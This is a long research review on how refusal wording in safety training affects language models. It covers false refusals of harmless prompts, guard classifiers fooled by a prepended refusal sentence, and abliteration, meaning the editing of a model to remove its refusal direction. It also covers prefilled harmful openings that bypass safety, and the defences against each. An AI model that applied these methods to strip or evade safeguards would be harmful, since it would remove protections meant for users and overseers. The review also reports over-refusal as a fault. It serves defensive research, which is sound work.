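With 250 prompts, two equally good models could easily differ by up to about 0.09 by chance. Llama's gain of 0.16 and Mistral's of 0.14 are larger than that, but Qwen's gain of 0.06 is not, and Gemma gained nothing.

Mistral also became less safe, with its compliance with harmful AdvBench prompts rising from 0.01 to 0.10. Part of its improvement on harmless prompts may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to refuse anything. Some of the 15 statements are gentle, such as one that begins "I want to be helpful, but", and a gentle opening makes a reply less firmly committed to refusing than a blunt one does. This might explain the rise, but Kim and Kim do not break the results down by statement, so the explanation is untested.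 Varied wording did not reduce compliance with harmful requests in any of the four models, either on AdvBench or on a second set, MaliciousInstruct.

Moving the stock statement to the end of the response reduced false refusals more than rewording it did in three models, and almost as much in Mistral. The training data was as repetitive as before, but the repeated sentence no longer came first. Position therefore accounts for a good part of the false refusals that might be attributed to wording. This fits the rival account, in which the first tokens determine what kind of reply follows, whatever words they are.

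### A fixed opening as a signal

Placing "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale in training lowered the rate at which Llama answered harmless XSTest prompts from 0.71 to 0.44, close to the 0.39 for stock refusals, even though the phrase contains no hint of refusal. The other three models also answered fewer harmless prompts than with the rationale alone. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained with this prefix thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on rationales alone described a repair with epoxy putty.

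A base model would not normally follow a polite thank-you with a warning, so the models must have learned this continuation from the 256 examples. Fine-tuning on a small set can evidently change what a model writes after an opening, as well as the opening itself.

The prefix experiment doesn't show whether a repeated opening does harm by itself or only when it marks one class of request. Kim and Kim added the phrase to the safety responses but not to the 1,024 ordinary ones, so it was a reliable sign that a warning would follow. Training a model with the phrase before every response would test this, because the opening would be just as repetitive but would no longer indicate which kind of reply followed.

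Kim and Kim looked for such associations more directly with the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, they made a version of the training data in which only the responses to requests containing that word, about 51 of the 256, began with a refusal statement. The other responses contained only rationales. They then tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word.

With the refusal statement attached to "shoot", Llama answered 72% of the harmless questions about shooting, compared with 88% after training on rationales alone. For "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36%, but this overstates the word's effect, because the rate also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to any of the other four words. A better comparison is between the model trained with the statement on a given word and the four trained with it on other words. By that measure, the answer rate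 on questions containing the marked word was lower by an average of 15 percentage points for Mistral, 11 for Llama and Gemma, and 8 for Qwen. It was lower in all 20 combinations of model and word.

Each difference is small, since one question is worth two points, but their consistency is good evidence that a model can associate a refusal statement with a word in the request. The experiment compares responses with and without a statement, so it doesn't show that varying the statements would weaken the association.

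### How certain the model is about its first word

Refusal statements make the first token of a model's reply more predictable, even on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, Llama's average first-token entropy was 0.04 nats with stock statements and 1.11 with rationales alone. If only two first tokens were possible, an entropy of 0.04 nats would mean that one had a probability of about 99.3%. The difference was also large on XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, with averages of 0.25 and 0.84. It was small on ordinary instructions, at 0.62 and 0.76. The other three models showed the same pattern.

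Low entropy may not be the cause of false refusals, because a model that used all 15 varied openings equally often would have high entropy and could still refuse every time. Kim and Kim report first-token entropy only for the models trained on stock statements and on rationales alone. The same measurement for the varied-wording model would have shown whether it learned to use the full range of openings or mostly used a few.

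To find out which words in a prompt the first token depends on, the researchers replaced each word's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) in turn with an average embedding for blank space, and recorded how the entropy changed. They then sorted the influential words by hand. Across 79 XSTest prompts, the model trained on rationales alone depended on meaningful words in 78. The model trained with refusal statements depended on risky words in 48, meaningless words in 24 and meaningful words in seven.

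The contrast is striking, but the measure has two weaknesses. First, a risky word can also be the meaningful one, as "terminate" is in a question about ending a program, so assigning words to categories takes some judgement. Second, the two models start from different entropies, and an entropy near zero can barely fall further, so changes of the same size may not mean the same thing for both.

### Small training sets and automatic judges

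Released models refuse far fewer harmless prompts than the models in this experiment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went through Meta's full post-training, answered 85% of the XSTest prompts and complied with 7% of AdvBench. The experiment can therefore show which kind of response causes more false refusals, but its rates are a poor guide to those of models in use.

Adding more safety data made Llama answer fewer harmless prompts when the data used stock refusals. When Kim and Kim raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, the share of safety examples in the training mix rose from a fifth to two thirds. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 48% to 16% with refusal statements alone and from 39% to 35% with statements and rationales, but barely changed with rationales alone. A short refusal repeated thousands of times seems to become the default reply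 to anything that sounds risky. Rationales also worked better for Llama-3.1-70B, which answered 75% of the harmless prompts after training on them and 50% after training on full responses.

The effect also occurs without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put five example exchanges, three of them about harmful requests, into the prompt of an untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The XSTest rate was 0.81 when the three safe replies contained only rationales and 0.52 when they also contained refusal statements. No parameters changed, so gradients during training can't alone explain this result. The model may be imitating the format of the examples.

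The scoring is a more serious concern. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged whether each reply to a harmless prompt complied, and it was instructed to count any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the reply went on to answer the question. Under this rule, one reply about shooting a goal in football is a refusal because it began by apologising that an AI has no physical abilities, although it then gave tips on shooting. The reported rates therefore combine withheld answers with needless apologies, and models trained to apologise first will score badly even when they answer the question.

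Five graduate students checked 550 replies, and their judgements agreed well with the strict judge's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But all the replies came from the model trained on rationales alone, which should be the least prone to apologising. Agreement could be lower for models trained on stock refusals. A second judge, GPT-5.1, gave nearly the same XSTest rates for Llama, 0.38 with stock responses and 0.70 with rationales. But it followed the same protocol, and Kim and Kim do not report its results for varied wording.

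On harmful prompts, a judge may err in the other direction and rate a harmful reply as safe because it includes a polite refusal. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tested language models as safety evaluators, lists apologies as a possible source of error because they so often accompany safe replies. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested eight automatic judges and found that most barely changed their verdicts when someone added framing to an unchanged reply. But adding a short refusal before harmful text reversed 19.9% of one judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts, even though its instructions warned about that case. If Kim and Kim's judge had the same fault, the models trained on stock statements would appear safer than they are, which would make the low harmful rate of the rationale-only models more impressive.

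### Did varied wording make the models harder to attack?

Kim and Kim also ran their models on four benchmarks that include jailbreak prompts: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench. The average rates of harmful compliance were:

| Model | Statement only | Rationale only | Statement and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
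| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Training without the refusal statement did not make the models less safe, but training on the statement alone made three of them less safe. The models trained on bare refusals may have had less to learn from, since an 89-character sentence contains little information about what is wrong with a request. Extra length could also explain the difference, because these tests did not include the one-sentence rationales that settled this question for false refusals.

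The appendices report results on these benchmarks only for the three versions in the table, not for the varied-wording models, and none of the experiments fixes the start of a reply. Kim and Kim's evidence on varied wording therefore covers only false refusals and direct harmful requests. It does not support the claim that varied refusals make a model harder to attack (link D), and the rise in Mistral's harmful compliance is weak evidence against it.

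### The same shortcut in guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that reads a request and a reply and decides whether the reply is harmful. It doesn't generate answers, so researchers can use it to study refusal wording without the complication that each generated token affects the next. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audits two datasets that developers use to train guard models. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In the other dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

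The counts show how well a guard could do without reading for content. Suppose it called every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful. In the WildGuardMix subset it would be right about all 10,651 refusals and the 8,341 harmful answers, and wrong about 2,294 replies that comply without doing harm:

$$\frac{10{,}651 + 8{,}341}{21{,}286} = 89.2\%$$

For GR-Train the same rule would be right 93.2% of the time.

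A model doesn't necessarily use every correlation in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two classifiers on the same sentence pairs, and one ignored word patterns that the other relied on. Feng and colleagues therefore tested the guards' behaviour. They added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and counted the responses for which at least one changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. They used three sentences that don't refuse as controls.

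| Guard | Training data | Changed verdicts, refusal sentence | Changed verdicts, control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard-7B had flagged only 67.4% of the harmful responses, so the added sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts on them. The guards trained on Aegis2 reacted barely more to refusals than to the controls. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that refuse directly, offer other help, explain the harm or change the subject.

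This looks like good evidence for varied data, but the variety in Aegis2 comes mainly from safe replies that don't refuse, not from differently worded refusals. Those replies give a guard a reason to look for other signs of safety. If WildGuardMix contained sixteen differently worded refusals, all labelled "unharmful", the rule above would still be right 89% of the time. The guards seem to respond more to the meaning of a refusal than to a particular phrase. A two-word fragment changed 4.6% of WildGuard-7B's verdicts, the full sentence changed 21.4%, and other wordings worked too. The products compared also differ in architecture and in much else about their training.

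The parallel with chat models is also incomplete because a refusal cue can affect a classifier anywhere in the text. A refusal sentence in the middle or at the end of a response still changed about 19% of WildGuard-7B's verdicts, and on a second test set it had its largest effect at the end. A classifier reads the whole text before giving a verdict, whereas a chat model's first tokens influence its later ones. The guard results support the idea that models learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, but they don't explain why safety in chat models is concentrated in the opening tokens.

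### Cues in the request

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied how models associate the wording of requests with refusal. For example, a harmful request for a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "create a video" and "Can you help me", and a model that learns to refuse the request may also learn to refuse these parts. They call such harmless cues refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest, then tested whether models refused what was left.

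An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before safety training and 71.4% after it. The rate fell to 45.4% for loose paraphrases that dropped much of the original detail. The closer a harmless request was to a harmful one from training, the more often the model refused it.

Xue and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the refusals unchanged. They added helpful answers to the cleaned requests and used these 248 examples as the harmless part of the training data, in place of about 22,000 general instructions. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%, and refusals of general questions from 57.2% to 21.1%. On the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, the attack success rate rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The original model refused too much to be useful, and a gentler training recipe would have left less to correct. Xue and colleagues also detected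 refusals by looking for set phrases, so they may have missed some.

Even so, the experiment shows that false refusals can drop sharply without any change to the refusals' wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that models fine-tuned on Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, the dataset that Kim and Kim used, rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely sounded toxic, and that the tendency appeared early in training. The paper gives a similar explanation, finding that models treat toxic and toxic-sounding prompts very similarly during training, so refusals learned for the first spill over to the second. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports a related fault in models that process both images and text, which learn to associate particular words in the question with refusing or not refusing.

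Similar prompts can't fully explain false refusals, because Kim and Kim used the same prompts in every version of the data and still got XSTest rates from 0.39 to 0.71. The refusal statement can't fully explain them either, since the model trained without any still rejected 29% of the harmless prompts. A developer who wants fewer false refusals has reason to change both the prompts and the responses.

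### Is "style" the right word?

Link C describes what the model learns as a style of answering, but researchers use "style" to mean several things. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, use it for the format a user requests, such as a list or a poem. They found that 32 of 36 models complied with harmful requests more often when the request named a format than when it stated only the harmful aim. Fine-tuning a model on harmless lists made it more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists. Both findings concern how a surface feature of the request makes the model less likely to refuse, and neither involves the wording of refusals.

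A model's refusals can change in register, meaning their vocabulary and framing, while the model keeps refusing. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, which usually turns away questions about its own instructions by talking about being a language model. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and ordinary prompts, then added that difference to its activations while it responded to questions about itself. The rate of words and phrases about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, whereas adding a random change of the same size left the rate between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it now justified its refusals as though the questions were dangerous.

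This suggests that whether a model refuses is at least partly separable from how it words the refusal, and that safety training teaches more than "a style". But the evidence is thin. Each measurement uses ten prompts and one family of models. The list of content words includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so some of the increase is a shift towards formulaic refusals. The added change also comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so it may carry information about both harm and wording.

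A second experiment in the same work shows how easily a change of wording can be mistaken for a change of behaviour. Khindkar and Povarova switched off internal features that respond to questions about the model itself. A classifier that looks for refusal phrases measured a refusal rate of 100% on such questions before the change and 35% after it. A language model judge found that 40% of the replies after the change were formal refusals, 50% avoided the question in softer terms, and only 10% did neither.

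## Does repeated wording make refusal easier to remove from inside the model?

People who download an open-weight model can edit its parameters, and some do so to stop it from refusing. Labunets argues that repeated refusal openings make this easier because they train the model to refuse through almost the same internal change every time. If so, varied openings could make refusal harder to remove by editing (link D), even if they left the model's safety concentrated in the first few tokens.

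### The refusal direction

While a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which every layer updates. In OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, the model Labunets studied, the list has 2,048 numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in 2,048-dimensional space, so they can study which direction activations move when the text changes.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the average activations on harmful and harmless requests just before the reply begins, and used the difference between them as the refusal direction. Erasing this one direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities. Adding the direction made the model refuse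 harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing one direction therefore tests how concentrated refusal is, because a model's refusals should disappear if they depend on that direction alone and mostly survive if they depend on many. The result also depends on the prompt. After removal, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of HarmBench requests with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and to 79.9% without it.

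*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies the idea of a single direction. It computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ, but pushing a model along any of them produces nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The kinds of refusal share a core set of features, and the features specific to each kind mainly affect the refusal's style. A model could therefore have many directions that affect how it words a refusal but only a few that affect whether it refuses.

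### From repeated openings to one direction

Labunets traces the refusal direction to the loss on the first token of each training refusal. The model's last layer has an output vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a token's score depends on how well its vector matches the final activation. If the refusal begins with token $r$, the gradient of the first-token loss with respect to that activation is

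$$g = -w_r + \sum_v P(v)\, w_v$$

Training moves the activation against the gradient, towards the refusal token's output vector $w_r$ and away from a weighted average of the output vectors of the tokens that the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the data starts with the same token, $w_r$ is the same in every example, so all the examples push in nearly the same direction unless the weighted average varies a great deal.

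Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which for first tokens is 1 divided by the share of the most common one. Sixteen equally common openings can give a stable rank of 16, but the maximum can be lower in a small dataset. With $N$ refusals and $m$ openings, the stable rank cannot exceed $N/\lceil N/m \rceil$. For example, 40 refusals with 16 openings can reach at most 13.3, because at least one opening must occur three or more times.

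The gradients vary much less than the first tokens do, because the term that comes from the model's own predictions is often similar across examples. Suppose the model always opens with the same compliant token before training, and all output vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The gradient for a refusal that begins with token $k$ is then $w_{\text{comply}} - w_k$. With $m$ equally common openings, the gradients have a stable rank of $2m/(m+1)$, which is below 2 for any $m$.

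The same example gives a rough idea of how much variety could help. Suppose that training shifts each activation against its own gradient, by an equal amount, and that removal deletes the part of each shift that lies along the average shift. Training gave each refusal token a lead in score over the compliant token, and a share $(m-1)/(2m)$ of that lead survives:

| Equally common openings | Stable rank of first tokens | Stable rank of gradients | Share of the lead that survives removal |
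|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.60 | 38% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.88 | 47% |

Varying the openings helps in this example, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. The surviving share cannot exceed one half, because every example still contains the same push away from compliance.

The example also depends on the model connecting each request with its own opening. If a developer instead assigns sixteen openings to requests at random, the best a model can do on a new request is give each opening a probability of 1/16, and it can do that with the same shift in activation every time. Removing that shift would remove all sixteen openings. Randomly assigned openings may therefore protect only the examples that the model has memorised, while openings that depend on the request could protect more widely. Labunets does not test this distinction.

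### Where the direction comes from in OLMo

To check the link between training and the refusal direction, Labunets took one tiny training step on a single example and measured the change in the model's activation. He then undid the step and repeated this for other examples. The changes from training on refusals resembled the differences between the activations on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones. Both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts, far below the maximum of 60.

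The directions only partly matched. At a middle layer, the main axis of the training changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, where 1 means parallel and two random directions in this space would typically score about 0.02. Training towards random English words or harmful answers pushed the activation along roughly the same axis in the opposite direction. This is expected in a model that already refuses, because training it towards any other kind of first word moves it away from refusal. Labunets made these measurements on the finished model, so they show what further refusal training would do and only suggest what the original training did.

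The versions of OLMo released after each training stage give more direct evidence about the timing. The base model rarely refused, and removal had almost no effect on it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction. That direction stayed much the same through DPO and reinforcement learning, but removing it was considerably more effective after those stages than after supervised fine-tuning. Something other than the direction's geometry must explain the difference. The gradient argument doesn't, because it covers only supervised fine-tuning.

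### Do varied openings make removal harder?

Labunets first varied the refusal openings without training the model. One test paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 short phrases, each with a different first token. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of phrases. At the last layer it soon levelled off, as in the example above, because the model's own predictions stayed the same. In a middle layer it was about 2.3 times as high.

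A second test used the nine sets of WildJailbreak prompts with increasingly varied openings. On the more varied sets, the model's activations had a higher stable rank, and removal raised the rate of harmful answers by less and lowered the refusal rate by slightly less.

That result is weak evidence that varied training data makes refusal harder to remove, because the test changed only the prompts, not the model. A set of prompts whose reference responses begin in 16 different ways probably covers a wider range of requests than a set whose responses all begin with "I". Varied requests could by themselves produce varied activations, which a single direction would fit less well. Removal could therefore work less well on the more varied set whatever refusals the model had trained on.

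The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets paired the same 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common first tokens, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo on each version. For each copy, Labunets used the earliest checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the copies would start from similar refusal rates. The copies trained on more first tokens had activations with a higher stable rank, and removal lowered their refusal rates by less.

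Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. The largest drop in the refusal rate after removal was 0.55 for the copy trained on 8 openings (22 fewer refusals on 40 questions) and 0.375 for the copy trained on 16 (15 fewer). This difference of seven questions could easily arise by chance. In both copies the drop became smaller as training continued, so the effect of removal also depends on how long a model trains on the same refusals.

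Of the three experiments, only this one changes the wording and trains on the result, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. The model has 1 billion parameters and already had a refusal direction from its original training. It learned to refuse harmless questions from a dataset small enough to memorise, with one example per batch. The loss covered only the first token, so the results may not apply to training on whole refusals.

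The removal test was also limited to a single direction. Labunets estimated that direction from the same prompts used to test its removal, which favours the attacker. But if variety works by spreading refusal over two or three directions, removing all of them may undo the benefit. Labunets leaves such attacks for later work and concludes that varied refusals alone are "unlikely a complete defense".

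### Refusals that explain before they decline

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed much more of the refusal than its first token. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction.) They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated trace in a model's activations, so they had GPT-4o write longer ones for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response gave a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. For example, the response to a request about faking email addresses began by explaining email spoofing.

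They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the combined data. The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions, and the last two columns give the quality of each model after removal:

| Model | Refusal before removal | Refusal after removal | Coherent replies after removal | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
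| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 46.8% |
| with extended refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 64.0% |
| with extended refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 59.6% |
| with extended refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 54.4% |

Before refusal was removed, the training lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. The larger losses in coherence and accuracy appeared only after removal, so they mainly affect someone who edits the model. The evaluation did not measure false refusals, although a model that has learned to treat so many topics with caution might decline more harmless requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues acknowledge that users also get longer replies than they need.

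The judge may have made the defence look somewhat stronger than it is, because it sorted replies into safe and unsafe and counted the safe ones as refusals. A garbled reply would count as a refusal, and a reply that gave the neutral overview without declining could too. If all the incoherent replies from the edited Llama model (10.9%) were counted as refusals, coherent refusals would still make up about 82% of replies, four times the rate without the defence. A second automatic judge gave similar rates, between 89.3% and 94.6%, but it also assessed safety rather than refusal.

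It is hard to tell which change protected the defended models, because extended refusals differ from stock ones in several ways. They are longer, the refusal comes after the overview, and their first words vary with the topic because they are specific to the request. The defended models also trained on thousands of extra safety examples, while the undefended ones had no further training. A fair control would be a model fine-tuned on the same 4,289 prompts with short stock refusals.

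The change in order could explain much of the effect. The refusal direction is computed from activations just before the reply begins, when an ordinary chat model is about to choose between "I cannot" and an answer. A model trained on extended refusals begins with an explanation whether or not it will refuse. The difference between harmful and harmless requests in those activations may no longer control the refusal, which comes a paragraph later, so removing the direction could leave the refusal intact. If so, a dataset with the same overview template in every response would work just as well.

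Wording could also have contributed. An overview starts with the subject of the request, so its first token depends on the request. Unlike openings drawn at random from a list, this variety should shift activations differently for different requests. Length alone seems a weaker explanation, since a long refusal that began "I cannot" would still have its decision in the first tokens. But longer responses also give the model more tokens from which to learn about harm, and Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test length, order and wording separately.

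They explain the effect by the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removal cut this distance by 38% in the original model and by 13% after training on extended refusals. This explanation fits the Llama results poorly. After removal, the original Llama model had a distance of 83.3 and refused 20.7% of harmful questions, while the defended model had a distance of only 61.0 and refused 92.7%. Continued refusal evidently doesn't depend on a large gap between the two averages.

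### Evidence from safety data in pretraining

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the small model SmolLM2-1.7B pretrained with different kinds of safety material. One version learned from harmful text rewritten as educational or cautionary stories. Others added tags that mark harmful content, dialogues that refuse harmful requests, or both. After abliteration, which edits a model's internals to remove refusal, the version with all three kinds of material kept most of its refusals, while the version with only the rewritten text lost many.

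They conclude that safety training should spread its signals widely instead of teaching "a narrow refusal style". The comparison is a weak test of that advice because none of the versions had refusal dialogues as its only safety ingredient. Adding refusal dialogues to the rewritten text made refusal harder to remove. The test also used only 50 harmful prompts, so each one moved the refusal rate by two percentage points.

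Qwen3 lost no refusals in this test, but in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) removed the refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and got harmful answers to 90.7% of requests. Different ways of estimating and removing a direction can evidently give opposite results for closely related models, so a refusal may survive only because the removal was done badly.

### Later defences mostly keep the wording

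The newer defences against removal do not rely on rewording refusals. Muhamed and colleagues edit a few neurons so that harmful requests produce a strong misleading signal, and anyone looking for the refusal direction finds this decoy instead. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced the attack success rate after ordinary removal from 85.1% to 1.8%.

Part of Muhamed and colleagues' method works against the idea that safety should move away from stock openings, because it rewards the model for scoring "I", "Sorry" and "cannot" above "Sure" and "Here" at the first token. Without that reward, the attack success rate after removal was 41.8%, and some models started to comply and then switched to a refusal mid-sentence, which they treat as a failure. A model can apparently resist removal while its first tokens remain as important as before, or become more so.

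Repeatedly estimating and removing a new direction weakened the protection. In the worst of eight rounds, the attack success rate was 65% for the decoy defence and 58% for the best defence that relies on further training. Some defences also had low attack success rates partly because they refused harmless prompts. One answered only 20.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model.

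*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) also misleads the search for a direction, then restores the correct signal in the next layer. Across four Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models, an automated search could lower the refusal rate to an average of 16.25% without this defence, but only to 71.75% with it. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later layers to recognise them. The benefit was small on Llama-3-8B and larger on Gemma-2-9B, but Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.

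The widest comparison of late 2026 is that of Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*. They tested seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four ways of editing refusal out of a model and one prefilling test. Their own defence, INSEP, trains a model until its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with harm scored from 0 to 1:

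| Defence | Harm after ordinary removal | Harm after automated search | Harm after a prefilled opening | Replies that address the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 98.7% |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 99.5% |
| Truong's aliases | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 52.7% |
| ReFAT, which trains the model to refuse with the direction removed | 0.734 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 98.8% |

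Truong's defence had the lowest harm after removal, but only because the model often stopped giving useful replies. Its average score across the models on a combined measure of safety and usefulness was 0.378, compared with 0.469 for no defence and 0.799 for INSEP.

INSEP keeps the old wording, since its training targets include the undefended model's own refusals, and it still reduced harm after ordinary removal by more than 90%. This bears directly on link D because it shows that a model does not need varied wording to resist removal. ReFAT gave little protection here against removal and made the model five times as harmful after a prefilled opening, which is a reason not to treat the two threats as one problem.

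Brugere and colleagues designed both the winning defence and the benchmark. They ran the rival defences at their published settings, but most of those they tuned improved, one by 0.32 on the combined measure. The prompts they used to find the refusal direction came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts, though INSEP gave similar protection in a separate test with unrelated prompts. The benchmark did not include extended refusals. The only published test of extended refusals that Brugere and colleagues list used one removal method and no competing defences, so its 92.7% is not comparable with the results above.

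Newer models have not become reliably harder to edit either. Richard Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared older and newer releases from several model families on 972 harmful prompts. After refusal directions were removed, the newer models retained between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. With a method that does not look for a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only the increase in the OLMo family clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The method that does not look for a direction is a particular problem for decoys, which protect a model by misleading that search.

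Fine-tuning on harmful examples bypasses all of these defences. After 100 steps, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.727 for harm without a defence and 0.717 with INSEP. Four of the seven defences did worse than having no defence.

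## Which training data lets a model recover from a bad start?

If Link D holds, more varied refusals would make a model harder to attack by prefilling. No published experiment appears to vary only the wording of refusals and then prefill the model's replies. Kim and Kim varied the wording but measured compliance, and Labunets varied the first token but measured how well refusal withstood attempts to remove it. Extended refusals, which explain a topic before declining, changed several things at once and were also tested against removal.

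The evidence is therefore indirect. Several groups kept the usual refusal wording and changed something else, such as where in a response the refusal comes or the order in which the model sees the examples. If models trained this way stop partway through harmful answers, recovery doesn't require varied wording, although variety might still help.

### Refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer

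Qi and colleagues built each recovery example from a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They kept the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and appended the refusal with no transition, so the result is incoherent as prose.

In half of the cases $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half, $k$ is a random whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely. On average, about 25 harmful tokens come before the refusal. Training minimises

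$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term covers only the refusal tokens. The harmful tokens $h_{\le k}$ are context, so this term doesn't directly train the model to write them. In the second term, $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ is the answer the model gave before this training. This term discourages the model from changing its ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

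Under the rival account, this should work because a refusal is very unlikely after a harmful opening, so its first token has a high loss. Because $k$ varies, this strong signal can fall at any of 101 positions instead of just one. The wording of the refusal doesn't have to change. In Qi and colleagues' illustration, it begins "I cannot fulfill your request", the usual style of the model they trained.

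Meta has not published the training pipeline for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on 256 of these triplets. The table gives attack success rates before and after:

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
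| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model lost little usefulness. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares replies with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

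A control with 256 extra ordinary refusals would show how much of the gain comes from the harmful openings. In the closest experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on more ordinary refusals, and prefilling still succeeded about three quarters of the time. They used a looser test, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Other defences gain from the same kind of data. When Brugere and colleagues added a training term for prefilled openings to rival methods and retrained them on Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT allowed substantially less harm after a prefilled opening. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that leaving harmful openings out of the training data made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less resistant to optimised text added to the request.

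### How far the protection reaches

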